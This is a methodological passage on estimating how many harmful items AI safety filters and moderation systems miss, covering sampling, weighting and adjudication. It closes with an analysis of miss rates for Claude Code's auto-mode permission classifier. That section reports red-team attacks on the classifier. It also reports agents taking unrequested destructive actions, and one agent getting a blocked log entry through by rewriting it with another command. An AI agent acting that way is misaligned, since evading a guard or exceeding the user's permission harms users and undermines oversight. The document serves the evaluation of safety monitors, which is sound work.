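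Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, a summary of how well a test separates sick from healthy people over all possible cut-offs. The true value was 0.750. The corrected estimates averaged 0.758 over 2,000 runs, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of only 100 people who all had the reference test would have been about as precise. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each run by bootstrapping, which means resampling the study's own data, but only 77% of the intervals contained the true value. Bootstrapping can't show the uncertainty when a study has found no misses, because every resample also contains none.

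A check that finds no harmful items still gives an upper bound on the number of misses. If a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3 / n. If the company had found no harmful sessions among its 1,000, it could have ruled out a share above 0.3%, or about 297 misses. Its measured recall would have been 100%, but it could have claimed only that recall was at least 57%.

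To claim a recall of at least 90% on this basis, the company would need to read about 6,700 unflagged sessions and find none that are harmful. Even a filter with 95% recall, which missed only 20 harmful sessions in all, would fail that test about three times in four, because the sample would include at least one of the 20.

### Bluesky's moderation measured from outside

Outsiders can rarely run such a check, because they see neither the traffic nor the filter's verdicts. The social network Bluesky, however, publishes both its posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from 2025 for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled their disagreements.

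The researchers found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22% (95% interval 11% to 41%). Bluesky had not labelled any of the posts that they considered safe.

The 22% combines the results of two processes. Software labels most sexual and graphic images within seconds, and it caught 6 of the 10 unsafe posts of these types (60%, with an interval from 31% to 83%). Human moderators handle rude, threatening and intolerant posts, often days later, and they had labelled none of the other 17. Moderators usually see only posts that somebody has reported or that have otherwise come to their attention, so Bluesky's procedure is itself partial verification.

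Two weaknesses in the study may make the measured recall too low. The data omits posts that Bluesky caught and took down before the researchers collected it. The researchers may also have applied stricter or different standards than the moderators. In a separate sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, they disagreed with about half of the "rude" labels, partly because they read replies without the surrounding conversation. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless posts as unsafe, about 10 of the 21 apparent misses would actually be harmless, and recall would be 35%, still low.

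Most large platforms report far higher figures for their automated moderation. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the recall that platforms reported under EU rules for the second half of 2025: 99% for X, 94% for TikTok, 73% for Instagram and 52% for Facebook. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. That gap probably reflects how YouTube calculated the two figures more than how well its filters work. The EU's template may add to the confusion. Under the wording quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, platforms report recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on harmful content that they did not remove.

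Singh and colleagues also looked for misses by taking 336 image posts that Bluesky's software had labelled and finding the most similar unlabelled post to each in a pool of 40 million. They ran these matches through a public version of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47, and read the other 289. They judged 36 of those 289 unsafe, or 12%, compared with 2% of the unlabelled posts in the random sample.

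This search can't produce a recall figure, because nobody knows what chance each missed post had of being selected, but it does help explain the misses. An image classifier gives Bluesky's software scores between 0 and 1 for many visual categories, and the software applies a label when certain scores pass a threshold. In 22 of the 36 posts, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold. The other 14 scored highly only in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Reviewers who checked the posts closest to the threshold would find many of the 22 but could easily miss the 14.

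### Sampling by the filter's score

When harm is rare, reviewers of a random sample spend most of their time on harmless items. The company in the example paid reviewers to read 997 harmless sessions to find 3 harmful ones. If the filter gives each session a risk score, the company can check more of the high-scoring sessions and then correct its estimate for the uneven sampling.

The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. Each harmful item that reviewers find counts as 1 / π items, where π is the chance that the sampling procedure had of selecting it. An item with a 1-in-18 chance stands for itself and 17 others like it:

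estimated misses = sum of 1 / π over the harmful unflagged items found

The Begg–Greenes correction is a simple case of this weighting. In the cancer example, 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had biopsies, so each of the 40 represents 10 patients, and the 5 cancers found among them become an estimated 50.

Suppose that 270 of the company's 297 misses are among the 9,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores, and 27 are among the other 90,000. The company still has a budget of 1,000 labels, and it spends half on each group. A typical result would be:

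| Unflagged sessions | Number | Read | Weight | Harmful sessions found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 9,000 | 500 | 18 | 15 | 270 |
| Lower scores | 90,000 | 500 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 400 / 670, or 60%. Without the weights, the company would have extrapolated from 15 harmful sessions out of 1,000 to 1,485 misses and estimated recall at 21%. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 98, compared with 171 for a simple random sample of the same size. With simple random sampling, the company would have to read about three times as many sessions to get the same standard error.

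The estimate is weakest for the group with lower scores, where finding nothing harmful in 500 checks is still consistent with a harmful share of 0.6%, or 540 sessions. That many extra misses would lower recall to 33%. A company worried about harmful sessions that its filter scored low should therefore spend more of its budget on checking that group, even though most of those checks will find nothing.

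Pinterest samples this way every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels the sample. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for items that could never be chosen. Dobi and colleagues report that the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Pinterest uses the sample to estimate prevalence, but the same weights would work for recall.

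Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring it. Using the square of the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score. With the fourth power, a violating item with a low score is very unlikely to be sampled, but if it is, it counts for a huge number of others. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate remained almost unbiased.

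*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) applies the idea directly to the recall of a language model that picks out paragraphs about wages from notes of meetings with firms. Its simulation drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of predicted probability and weighted the results. The recall estimates averaged 95%, the same as with random sampling, but their reported variance was 0.014 instead of 0.034.

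Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by dividing items into groups and then sampling by score within each group. They estimated overall error rates on six datasets. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, where the score was a poor guide, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did 1.65 times as well as random sampling. The combination therefore offers some protection against a misleading score, but on another dataset sampling by score alone was the best of the three.

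### Adding a second detector

A filter's own score is least useful for finding the harmful items that it rated as safe. A detector built on a different model, or a keyword search written by someone who knows the subject, may find some of them. Suppose the company runs a second detector on the 99,000 unflagged sessions. It flags 500, and reviewers read them all and find that 150 are harmful. Since the filter caught 400 harmful sessions and missed at least 150, its recall is at most 400 / 550, or 73%.

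To get an estimate as well as a limit, the company also needs a random sample of the 98,500 sessions that neither detector flagged. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 2 harmful ones, the estimate for all 98,500 is 197 harmful sessions. This brings the estimated total to 347 misses and the estimated recall to 54%. If the true number of misses is 297, the standard error of the estimated total is about 120, compared with 140 if all 1,500 labels were used on a simple random sample. This calculation applies the Begg–Greenes correction to each combination of verdicts, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests.

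The overlap between the detectors can also give an estimate of recall, without the random sample, but only if the second detector is as likely to flag the harmful sessions that the filter missed as the ones it caught. Suppose the second detector flags 500 harmful sessions, including 350 of the 400 that the filter caught. The filter therefore caught 350 of those 500, which suggests a recall of 70%. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

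Harmful sessions don't meet that condition, because blatant ones are easier for any detector to catch. In this example, the second detector found 350 of the filter's 400 catches (88%) but only 150 of its 297 misses (51%), so the estimate from the overlap overstates the filter's recall by 13 points. Agarwal and colleagues considered using the method to combine errors found by audits with errors found through users' appeals. Obvious errors are more likely to turn up in both, and the researchers rejected the estimate as "unstable to the point of uselessness".

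## Running an adjudication that can lower the score as well as raise it

A developer who re-checks only the disputed labels is doing partial verification against a better reference standard, because the filter's output helps determine which items get a more careful second review. As with unflagged traffic, the fix is for reviewers to also read a random sample of the items they would otherwise have skipped. If some of the items that both the filter and the original label marked harmless turn out to be harmful, recall goes down.

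The sample is one step in a longer procedure. In order, the developer should:

1. fix the policy, the filter version and the cut-off;
2. draw the items to re-check from all four cells of the two-by-two table;
3. hide the filter's verdict and the first label from the reviewers;
4. have at least two reviewers judge each item independently, with a rule for ties;
5. let reviewers mark an item as undecidable;
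6. score every filter in the comparison on the new labels;
7. publish both the raw and the adjudicated figures.

### Fixing the policy and the filter first

If the developer can still edit the policy after seeing the misses, a small change of wording can turn many of them into correct passes. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a single clause under which an assistant breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the three filters they tested had not been trained on such a rule, and on one dataset their recall for it was about 12 points lower than for the rules they had been trained to enforce. The third, WildGuard, had learned the rule and caught 91% of violations. A developer who dropped the clause after seeing the extra misses would report higher recall for an unchanged filter.

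Changing the filter during the review causes a similar problem. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied automatic detectors that label the behaviour of AI agents. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator rigged to return some wrong results. One detector recorded whether a wrong result had any bearing on the agent's later work. Compared with a human reviewer's labels, it missed 4 of 18 such results. The researchers then revised the underlying rules, and the new version caught all 18. But these same cases had prompted the revision, and the researchers warn that agreement measured this way is an upper bound, so fresh cases would give a fairer test. The cut-off also needs to be set in advance, since Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing it after seeing the results can overstate accuracy, especially in small studies.

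Readers can suspect this fault when a report gives no date or version number for the policy and the filter, or when the policy's exceptions closely match the filter's listed misses.

### Sampling all four cells

Some medical researchers have already modified discrepant analysis in this way. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found versions in which laboratories also retest some of the specimens on which the two tests agree. They would like more research on whether this removes the bias. If the laboratory samples the agreed specimens at random and weights the results, the extra retesting removes the bias that comes from choosing what to retest, but it cannot remove errors in the retest itself.

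FAR.AI's evaluation can serve as an example. After the blind review by Timm and colleagues, the evaluator had 188 hits and 58 known misses, a recall of 76%. The review had left out the 330 agreed negatives. A second person had labelled some of them, but FAR.AI used those labels only to measure agreement. Suppose that reviewers had re-read a random 66 of the 330 and found 2 harmful answers. This sample is invented, but the other counts are real. Each sampled answer stands for five, so:

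hidden misses ≈ 330 × 2 / 66 = 10

recall ≈ 188 / (188 + 58 + 10) = 73%

With 2 harmful answers in 66, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from 0.8% to 10.4%, or about 3 to 34 hidden misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 67% to 76%. (This allows only for chance in the sample of agreed negatives.) Other outcomes of the invented sample would have given these results:

| Harmful answers among the 66 | Estimated hidden misses | Recall | 95% interval |
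|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 71% to 76% |
| 2 | 10 | 73% | 67% to 76% |
| 4 | 20 | 71% | 64% to 74% |
| 6 | 30 | 68% | 61% to 72% |

Recall before adjudication was 71.5%. If the sample had contained four or more harmful answers, adjudication would have lowered that figure, which can never happen when reviewers see only the disagreements.

Reviewers also need to re-read a sample of the 186 agreed positives, although these matter less for recall. If they re-read 37 and found one harmless, the estimated number of hits would fall by about 5. Recall would stay at 73%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 2.3% to 3.7%.

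A paper with a one-sided review usually calls it an "error analysis" or a review of "failures", as *GLiGuard* and *HaloGuard 1.0* do. It may give the share of wrong labels among the misses and among the false alarms, but not among the items the filter apparently got right.

### The cost of reading agreed items

The obvious objection to reading agreed labels is that most of them are correct, so checking them wastes money. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides good evidence that wrong labels do cluster among failures. The study used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, because people had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. A reviewer who started with those images would find wrong labels more than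 five times as fast as one who chose images at random.

But those images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. The results for a single classifier are closer to the situation of a developer with one filter. One classifier that Guo tested failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those images had wrong labels. These figures imply that roughly two fifths of all the wrong labels were on images where the classifier agreed with the label, so a review of its failures would have missed them.

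Guo also corrected the scores on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that an earlier model could not classify. About half of these images come from ImageNet, so the new labels apply to them. When Guo accepted the new labels in addition to the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This method cannot lower a score, because an answer that matches a wrong original label still counts as correct. Guo then accepted only the new labels, on the 87% of images that had one, and accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% now counted as correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct now counted as wrong. A safety filter can also get credit for matching wrong labels, though the size of the effect may differ because detecting harm is a different task from classifying photographs.

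Checking failures first is therefore efficient, as long as the developer also samples the rest and weights the results. In the FAR.AI example, reviewers would read all 84 disagreements and one in five of the agreed answers, so they would read 187 answers instead of 600. The reviewers of HaloGuard 1.0 read 1,420 failures. Reading another 300 prompts, drawn at random from the agreed negatives, would have added about a fifth to their work. If they had judged all 300 harmless, Astroware could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agreed negatives were harmful.

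Leaving out the weights can undo the benefit. If FAR.AI added the 2 invented misses to the 58 known ones without weighting them, recall would be 188 / 248, still 76%. Adeniji and colleagues weighted their sample when testing a detector for "quiet replacement", in which an agent swaps a wrong calculator result for another value without re-running the calculation or mentioning the error. They sampled 30 of the 1,020 flagged events and 30 of the 2,148 unflagged ones. One annotator found quiet replacement in 20 of the flagged events and 10 of the unflagged ones. Without weights, recall would be 20 / 30, or 67%. The weighted estimate is 50%, because each unflagged event in the sample represented about twice as many events as each flagged one.

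### Hiding the verdict and the first label

When the people who apply the reference standard know the test's result, their judgement tends to move towards it. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* calls this "diagnostic review bias". *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warns that this bias inflates estimates of accuracy when the reference standard requires subjective interpretation, and requires researchers to report whether assessors knew the result.

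Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with language models. They asked paid annotators to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination with 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested tags. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked unaided, but the same output had an F1 of 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Annotators adopted most of the suggestions despite being told that they came from an AI. The tags were highly subjective and the annotators were not specialists, so experts who apply a clear safety policy may be harder to sway, although judging borderline prompts is also fairly subjective.

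*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agent guards and general-purpose models can recognise unsafe behaviour in 1,000 computer-generated records of AI agents at work. Before its release, five reviewers audited the whole set, with two people reading each record and a third settling disagreements. They changed five of the safe/unsafe labels, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Because they read every record, no filter's verdict could influence which labels they checked.

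The reviewers saw the existing labels, though, and it is easier to accept a label than to choose one independently. The labels for the type of failure give some reason for concern. The audit changed this label in 67 of about 500 unsafe records, or 13%, but when three annotators independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, 33% of their choices differed from the audited label. Part of this gap arises because the reviewers changed a label only if the record did not support it, whereas the annotators had to choose among 14 partly overlapping categories. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for the safe/unsafe labels, so it is hard to tell whether the audit changed only 5 in 1,000 because the labels were good or because the reviewers accepted them too readily.

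Adeniji and colleagues tried both approaches. In the first review, one of the researchers chose 90 traces (records of an agent's steps) and judged them with the automatic labels in view. The reviewer confirmed all of a trace's labels at once for 67 of the 90. Two other annotators then read 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any labels.

| Question | Agreement with the detector, labels visible | First blind annotator | Second blind annotator |
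|---|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from a wrong result? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Did the agent check the calculator's result? | 67 of 81 (83%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |

Blinding made no difference to agreement on whether an answer was correct, which anyone can check by comparing two numbers. On questions that call for judgement, agreement was lower in the blinded review. The comparison isn't a clean test of blinding, because the two reviews covered different traces and the researchers had revised the recovery detector after the first review. But the visible-label review had concentrated on traces that the detectors probably found difficult, which should have lowered its agreement.

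Hiding the verdict from reviewers may not be enough. A reviewer who knows that a batch contains only disagreements can guess that a harmless-looking prompt was labeled "harmful" and that the filter let it through. Shuffling in items on which the filter and the label agree makes such guesses unreliable, which is another reason to sample all four cells.

Sometimes reviewers need the filter's explanation, for example to understand why an obscure command is dangerous. Bertens and colleagues found a workable compromise in two medical studies, where the panel made one diagnosis without the new test's result and then a second with it. A developer could do the same, score the filter on the first set of verdicts and publish how many verdicts changed. Blinding is not routine in medicine either. Only 23 of the 81 studies in that review reported hiding the result of the test under evaluation from the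 panel. In an AI report, a statement that people "verified" or "confirmed" the labels is a warning sign if the report doesn't mention what those people could see.

### Two reviewers and a rule for ties

With a single reviewer, nobody can tell how much of the result is one person's opinion. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, the detector's recall on quiet replacement was 50% by one blind annotator's labels and 71% by the other's, and the two agreed on only 24 of the 42 events that both could decide.

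Much of the dispute was about the definition. One annotator had counted 8 events in which the agent repeated the identical calculation, which the definition excludes. Without these events, the detector's recall against that annotator's labels was 83%. A third reviewer using the written definition could have settled such cases. That reviewer should also be blind to the filter's verdict, since knowing it can influence the labels used to score the filter.

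Some rules for handling disagreement push the score in one direction. In a heart study that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the panel recorded the disease as absent when its members disagreed. If a safety team labeled prompts harmless whenever reviewers disagreed, many of the borderline prompts that filters tend to miss would no longer count as misses, and measured recall would rise. Only 36% of the studies in the review reported how they handled disagreements. Reviewers should also record their own verdicts before any discussion, because readers can't tell from a published consensus whether five people agreed or one persuaded the other four.

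Not every item needs two readers. In a study of ear disorders, *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, the researchers divided the patients between two panels of three experts and assigned 20 patients to both panels to measure agreement. A developer could similarly have two people read every disagreement and every sampled agreed negative, where one label can change the result substantially, but only some of the agreed positives.

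Two reviewers can still make the same mistake, and people who read hundreds of harmless messages in a row may overlook a harmful one. Mixing items with known answers into the batch can help detect these errors. Guo used such controls to test an annotator checking part of ImageNet-Hard. The annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never called a correct label wrong. Correcting for the misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%, with a wide interval of 40% to 90% because there were so few controls.

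### Items that nobody can decide

Some messages are ambiguous under any policy, and others make sense only with context the reviewers don't have. Reviewers who must choose between "harmful" and "harmless" will guess, and the developer will count some of the guesses as corrections. In the quiet-replacement study, one annotator left 13 of the 60 events undecided and the other left 5.

Deleting the undecidable items makes the test easier, since filters probably do worse on ambiguous messages than on clear ones. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of financial misinformation, removes items that its experts cannot settle but releases them separately as a set of hard cases, so others can test how much removing them changes the results. Without such a release, the main sign of deletion is a test set that is smaller in the adjudicated results than in the raw ones.

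The developer can instead calculate recall twice. For the lowest value, it counts undecidable items as harmful if the filter let them through and as harmless if the filter flagged them. For the highest value, it does the reverse. Suppose that in the FAR.AI example, reviewers could not decide 8 of the 58 known misses and one of the 66 sampled agreed negatives. The undecided answer in the sample adds five possible misses because it represents five answers. Recall would then be between 72% (188 / 261) and 76% (188 / 248), before allowing for sampling error.

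The range can be much wider. Guo had an annotator check 200 images from ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult photographs. The annotator marked 60 as unclear and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest. The share of wrong labels among all 200 is therefore 7% if every unclear image was labelled correctly and 37% if every one was labelled wrongly. Reporting only the 10% would hide most of this uncertainty.

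### The same labels for every filter

A developer that corrects the labels only for its own filter's failures, as Astroware did, gives that filter an advantage over its rivals. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of two tests for respiratory viruses, avoided this. Where the two tests disagreed, the researchers ran a third test on the stored specimens, took the majority result as the new reference and scored both tests against it. This treats the two tests equally, but it can still inflate both scores, because each test supplies one of the three results that decide the majority and nobody retested the specimens on which they agreed.

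When a developer tests several filters, the re-check sample should not depend on only one filter's errors. Two filters and a label produce eight combinations of verdicts, and the developer can draw some items from each. A simple random sample of the whole test set also works for any number of filters, though it will contain fewer disputed items.

Scoring two systems against the same labels can still favour one of them if it was trained on labels from the same source. Sandoval and Topcu built an add-on that overrules a safety filter when the filter is probably wrong. They used the same language model judge to label the add-on's training data and to score its results. The add-on improved the filter's agreement with the judge in all six combinations of filter and dataset. When they rescored the results against human labels, the add-on reduced agreement in two of the six. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge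 that the judge's labels don't treat the filter and the add-on symmetrically, and they published both comparisons.

### Publishing both sets of figures

Outsiders need the score on the original labels to compare the filter with earlier results, even if the adjudicated figure is the better estimate. The evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel, for example, kept its raw figures as the main result. A developer that has sampled all four cells has a stronger case for leading with the adjudicated figure, as long as it publishes how many items it read and how many labels it changed in each cell.

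If a developer publishes only the adjudicated score, readers can still use the number of label changes in each direction to work out the most that adjudication could have changed it. Li and colleagues scored models only on the corrected ATBench labels. The audit removed 4 records from the unsafe group and added 1, leaving 497, so it could not have changed any model's recall by more than 0.8 percentage points. With ten times as many changes in the same proportions, the limit would be 8 points, and readers would need the raw score.

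## Comparing miss rates across evaluations: Claude Code's auto mode

Two careful measurements of the same safety filter can give very different miss rates. Since March 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers have published figures from 5.7% to 81% for Claude Code's auto mode, and readers naturally compare them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's miss rate of 17% and then reports that external testing found one as high as 81%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did that testing in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests they built. They warn that their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's and attribute the gap to a different workload. That is probably the main reason, but the tests also differ in what they count and in how actions were judged dangerous.

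### Which actions the classifier judges

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check because these actions change nothing. In auto mode, it also allows edits to files inside the project folder because a developer can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule allowing them.

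The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor text planted in a web page could persuade the classifier to approve something. As a result, the classifier often cannot check whose files or jobs a command will affect.

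### The published miss rates

| Date (2026) | Harmful actions | Who or what decided that they were harmful | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | The employee refused the action, or somebody flagged it later | about 9 of 52 | 17% |
| March | Artificial attempts to leak data | The people who generated them | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% |
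| April | All harmful actions in AmPermBench | A fixed rule, applied by a language model | 115 of 142 | 81.0% |
| April | The AmPermBench actions that reached the classifier | The same rule and model | 64 of 91 | 70.3% |
| August | Dangerous commands planted in paid testers' sessions | The study's designers | 116 of 1,053 | 11% |
| August | Apollo Research's attacks, before and after Anthropic strengthened the guard | Apollo Research | no counts | 12%, then 7% |

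Anthropic published only percentages for the two March tests, so the counts in the table are inferred. It reports a 6.6% miss rate for the first stage alone on the 52 real actions. No whole number of misses produces that figure (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

### Fifty-two incidents that somebody noticed

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the agent actually attempted these actions while trying to help. With 9 misses in 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

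The interval does not allow for the set's bias towards conspicuous actions, which arises because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic's August study gives an idea of how much this can matter. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a dangerous command, recorded whether the tester approved it, and ran auto mode on the same commands. The totals that Anthropic published are enough to reconstruct the whole table:

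| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 | 4% |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 | 12% |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 | 11% |

If Anthropic had kept only the commands that testers refused, it would have measured a miss rate of 4% instead of 11%. The commands that people overlooked were also harder for the classifier to catch. The March figure is probably biased in the same direction, but the bias may be smaller, since that set includes actions that somebody flagged later and Anthropic's employees know their own systems better than hired testers know a practice project.

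During development, Anthropic also tuned the first stage for high recall on the 52 incidents and used them to decide what the classifier should see, which is another reason to suspect that 17% is too low. But 17% could also be too high, because an employee can refuse an action for being unhelpful. If any such actions got through the curation, the classifier was right to allow them, but they would be counted as misses.

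### How AmPermBench arrived at 81%

AmPermBench contains 128 requests for four kinds of routine work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Ji and colleagues varied how explicit each request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at stake. They had an agent carry out the requests in isolated containers with mock command-line tools, and judged the 253 actions that changed something.

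AmPermBench concentrates on the cases that are hardest for auto mode. For nearly every harmful action in the benchmark, the issue is how far the user's permission extends. In one request, for example, the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", but the container also holds a colleague's job with the same ticket number, which the agent must leave alone. Anthropic found that misjudging the extent of permission also caused most of the misses it examined among its own incidents. The classifier identified the danger but treated a remark such as "clean up the PR" as consent to something more drastic.

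The effect of such a difference in case mix is easy to calculate, because an overall miss rate is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of each kind of item × miss rate on that kind)

The guard missed 5.7% of Anthropic's artificial leaks and 70.3% of the AmPermBench actions that reached the classifier. On a test set with 82% of its items like the artificial leaks and 18% like the AmPermBench actions, it would miss about 17% (0.82 × 5.7% + 0.18 × 70.3%), the same rate as on the real incidents. The real incidents were not such a mixture, but one guard can produce all three miss rates without any change in its behaviour.

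The false-alarm rates support this explanation. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, while Ji and colleagues measured 31.9% on the harmless actions that reached the classifier. A different cut-off would have raised one error rate and lowered the other. Since both were far higher in AmPermBench, its harmful and harmless items must be harder to tell apart, or its labels must be worse. Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 17% as a result on production traffic, but only the 0.4% came from ordinary traffic.

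The 81% miss rate includes 51 harmful edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Many happened because the agent could not find the expected command and instead edited a file that listed the jobs or stored objects. This is a real gap for teams that keep live configuration in project files, but on an ordinary cluster, changing a local list of jobs would not usually cancel any of them. The 81% describes auto mode as a whole, so 70.3% is the closer match for Anthropic's 17%, which describes the two classifier stages. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses in the 81% figure. Without that kind of work, the end-to-end miss rate would be 37 / 58, or 64%.

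**Unit of analysis.** AmPermBench counts each action separately, and an agent may try another command after the guard blocks one. In one session, the agent tried to log that it had cancelled two jobs, one of which belonged to a colleague. Auto mode blocked the command, then allowed the same entry when the agent wrote it with a different command. The miss rate is 50% if counted by action, but the whole session counts as a miss if counted by session, because the entry went through. In another session, the agent ran a script that only printed which jobs it would cancel, then ran the version that cancelled them, and the judge recorded two misses. The August study had one planted command per session, so both ways of counting would give the same miss rate.

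For the reference standard, a fixed rule listed the jobs, branches or files that each request authorised, and Claude Opus, a language model, decided which of them each action touched. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82, which is consistent with a calculation over their four outcome categories (catch, miss, false alarm and correct pass). Part of that agreement is automatic, because the log already records whether the guard blocked the action. For the harmful/harmless labels alone, 88% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76.

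The researchers also report that reversing the six disputed labels changes the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. But the six came from a sample of one action in five, so they represent about 30 disputed labels among the 253. If all 30 were counted as misses but were actually harmless, the miss rate would be 85 / 112, or 76%. If all 30 were counted as correctly allowed but were actually misses, it would be 145 / 172, or 84%. Errors on this scale could not explain the difference from 17%. The logs contain apparent mistakes of both kinds. The judge labeled an edit to the colleague's job safe because it had listed no target for the edit, and it labeled the script that only printed its plan harmful.

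Some of the labels also depend on information the classifier did not have. The requests refer to the production queue as "the shared-use lane". The agent can look up this term in the project's files, but the classifier does not receive what the agent read. The cause of a miss makes no difference to a user whose colleague loses a job in the queue, but it matters to a developer because better reasoning would not fix a miss caused by missing information.

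The AmPermBench results describe auto mode in April 2026. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The default mode has changed too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default on only some plans until version 2.1.283 made it the built-in starting mode on all of them. An evaluator who did not set the mode could therefore test the classifier in one version and manual approval in another. Evaluators can handle such changes by fixing the version. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, kept Claude Code at version 2.1.206 and recorded one exception for a new model that this version could not run.

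### Planted commands and red-team attacks

The commands in the August study were "clearly dangerous", and no tester had asked for them. The classifier therefore rarely had to decide whether a vague remark amounted to permission, which makes the set easier than AmPermBench. The 95% interval around the study's 11% miss rate runs from about 9% to 13%, entirely inside the interval for the March incidents, so the two figures are not evidence that the classifier improved between them. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If it reused a few dozen commands many times, the interval should be wider.

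Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The fall from 12% to 7% combines attacks that Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo had kept back. On the attacks it kept back, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old version missed 12% of them, the new rate would be:

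0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, although Anthropic does not report a separate rate or any counts. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used a language model to grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. The grading covered serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The model identified such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

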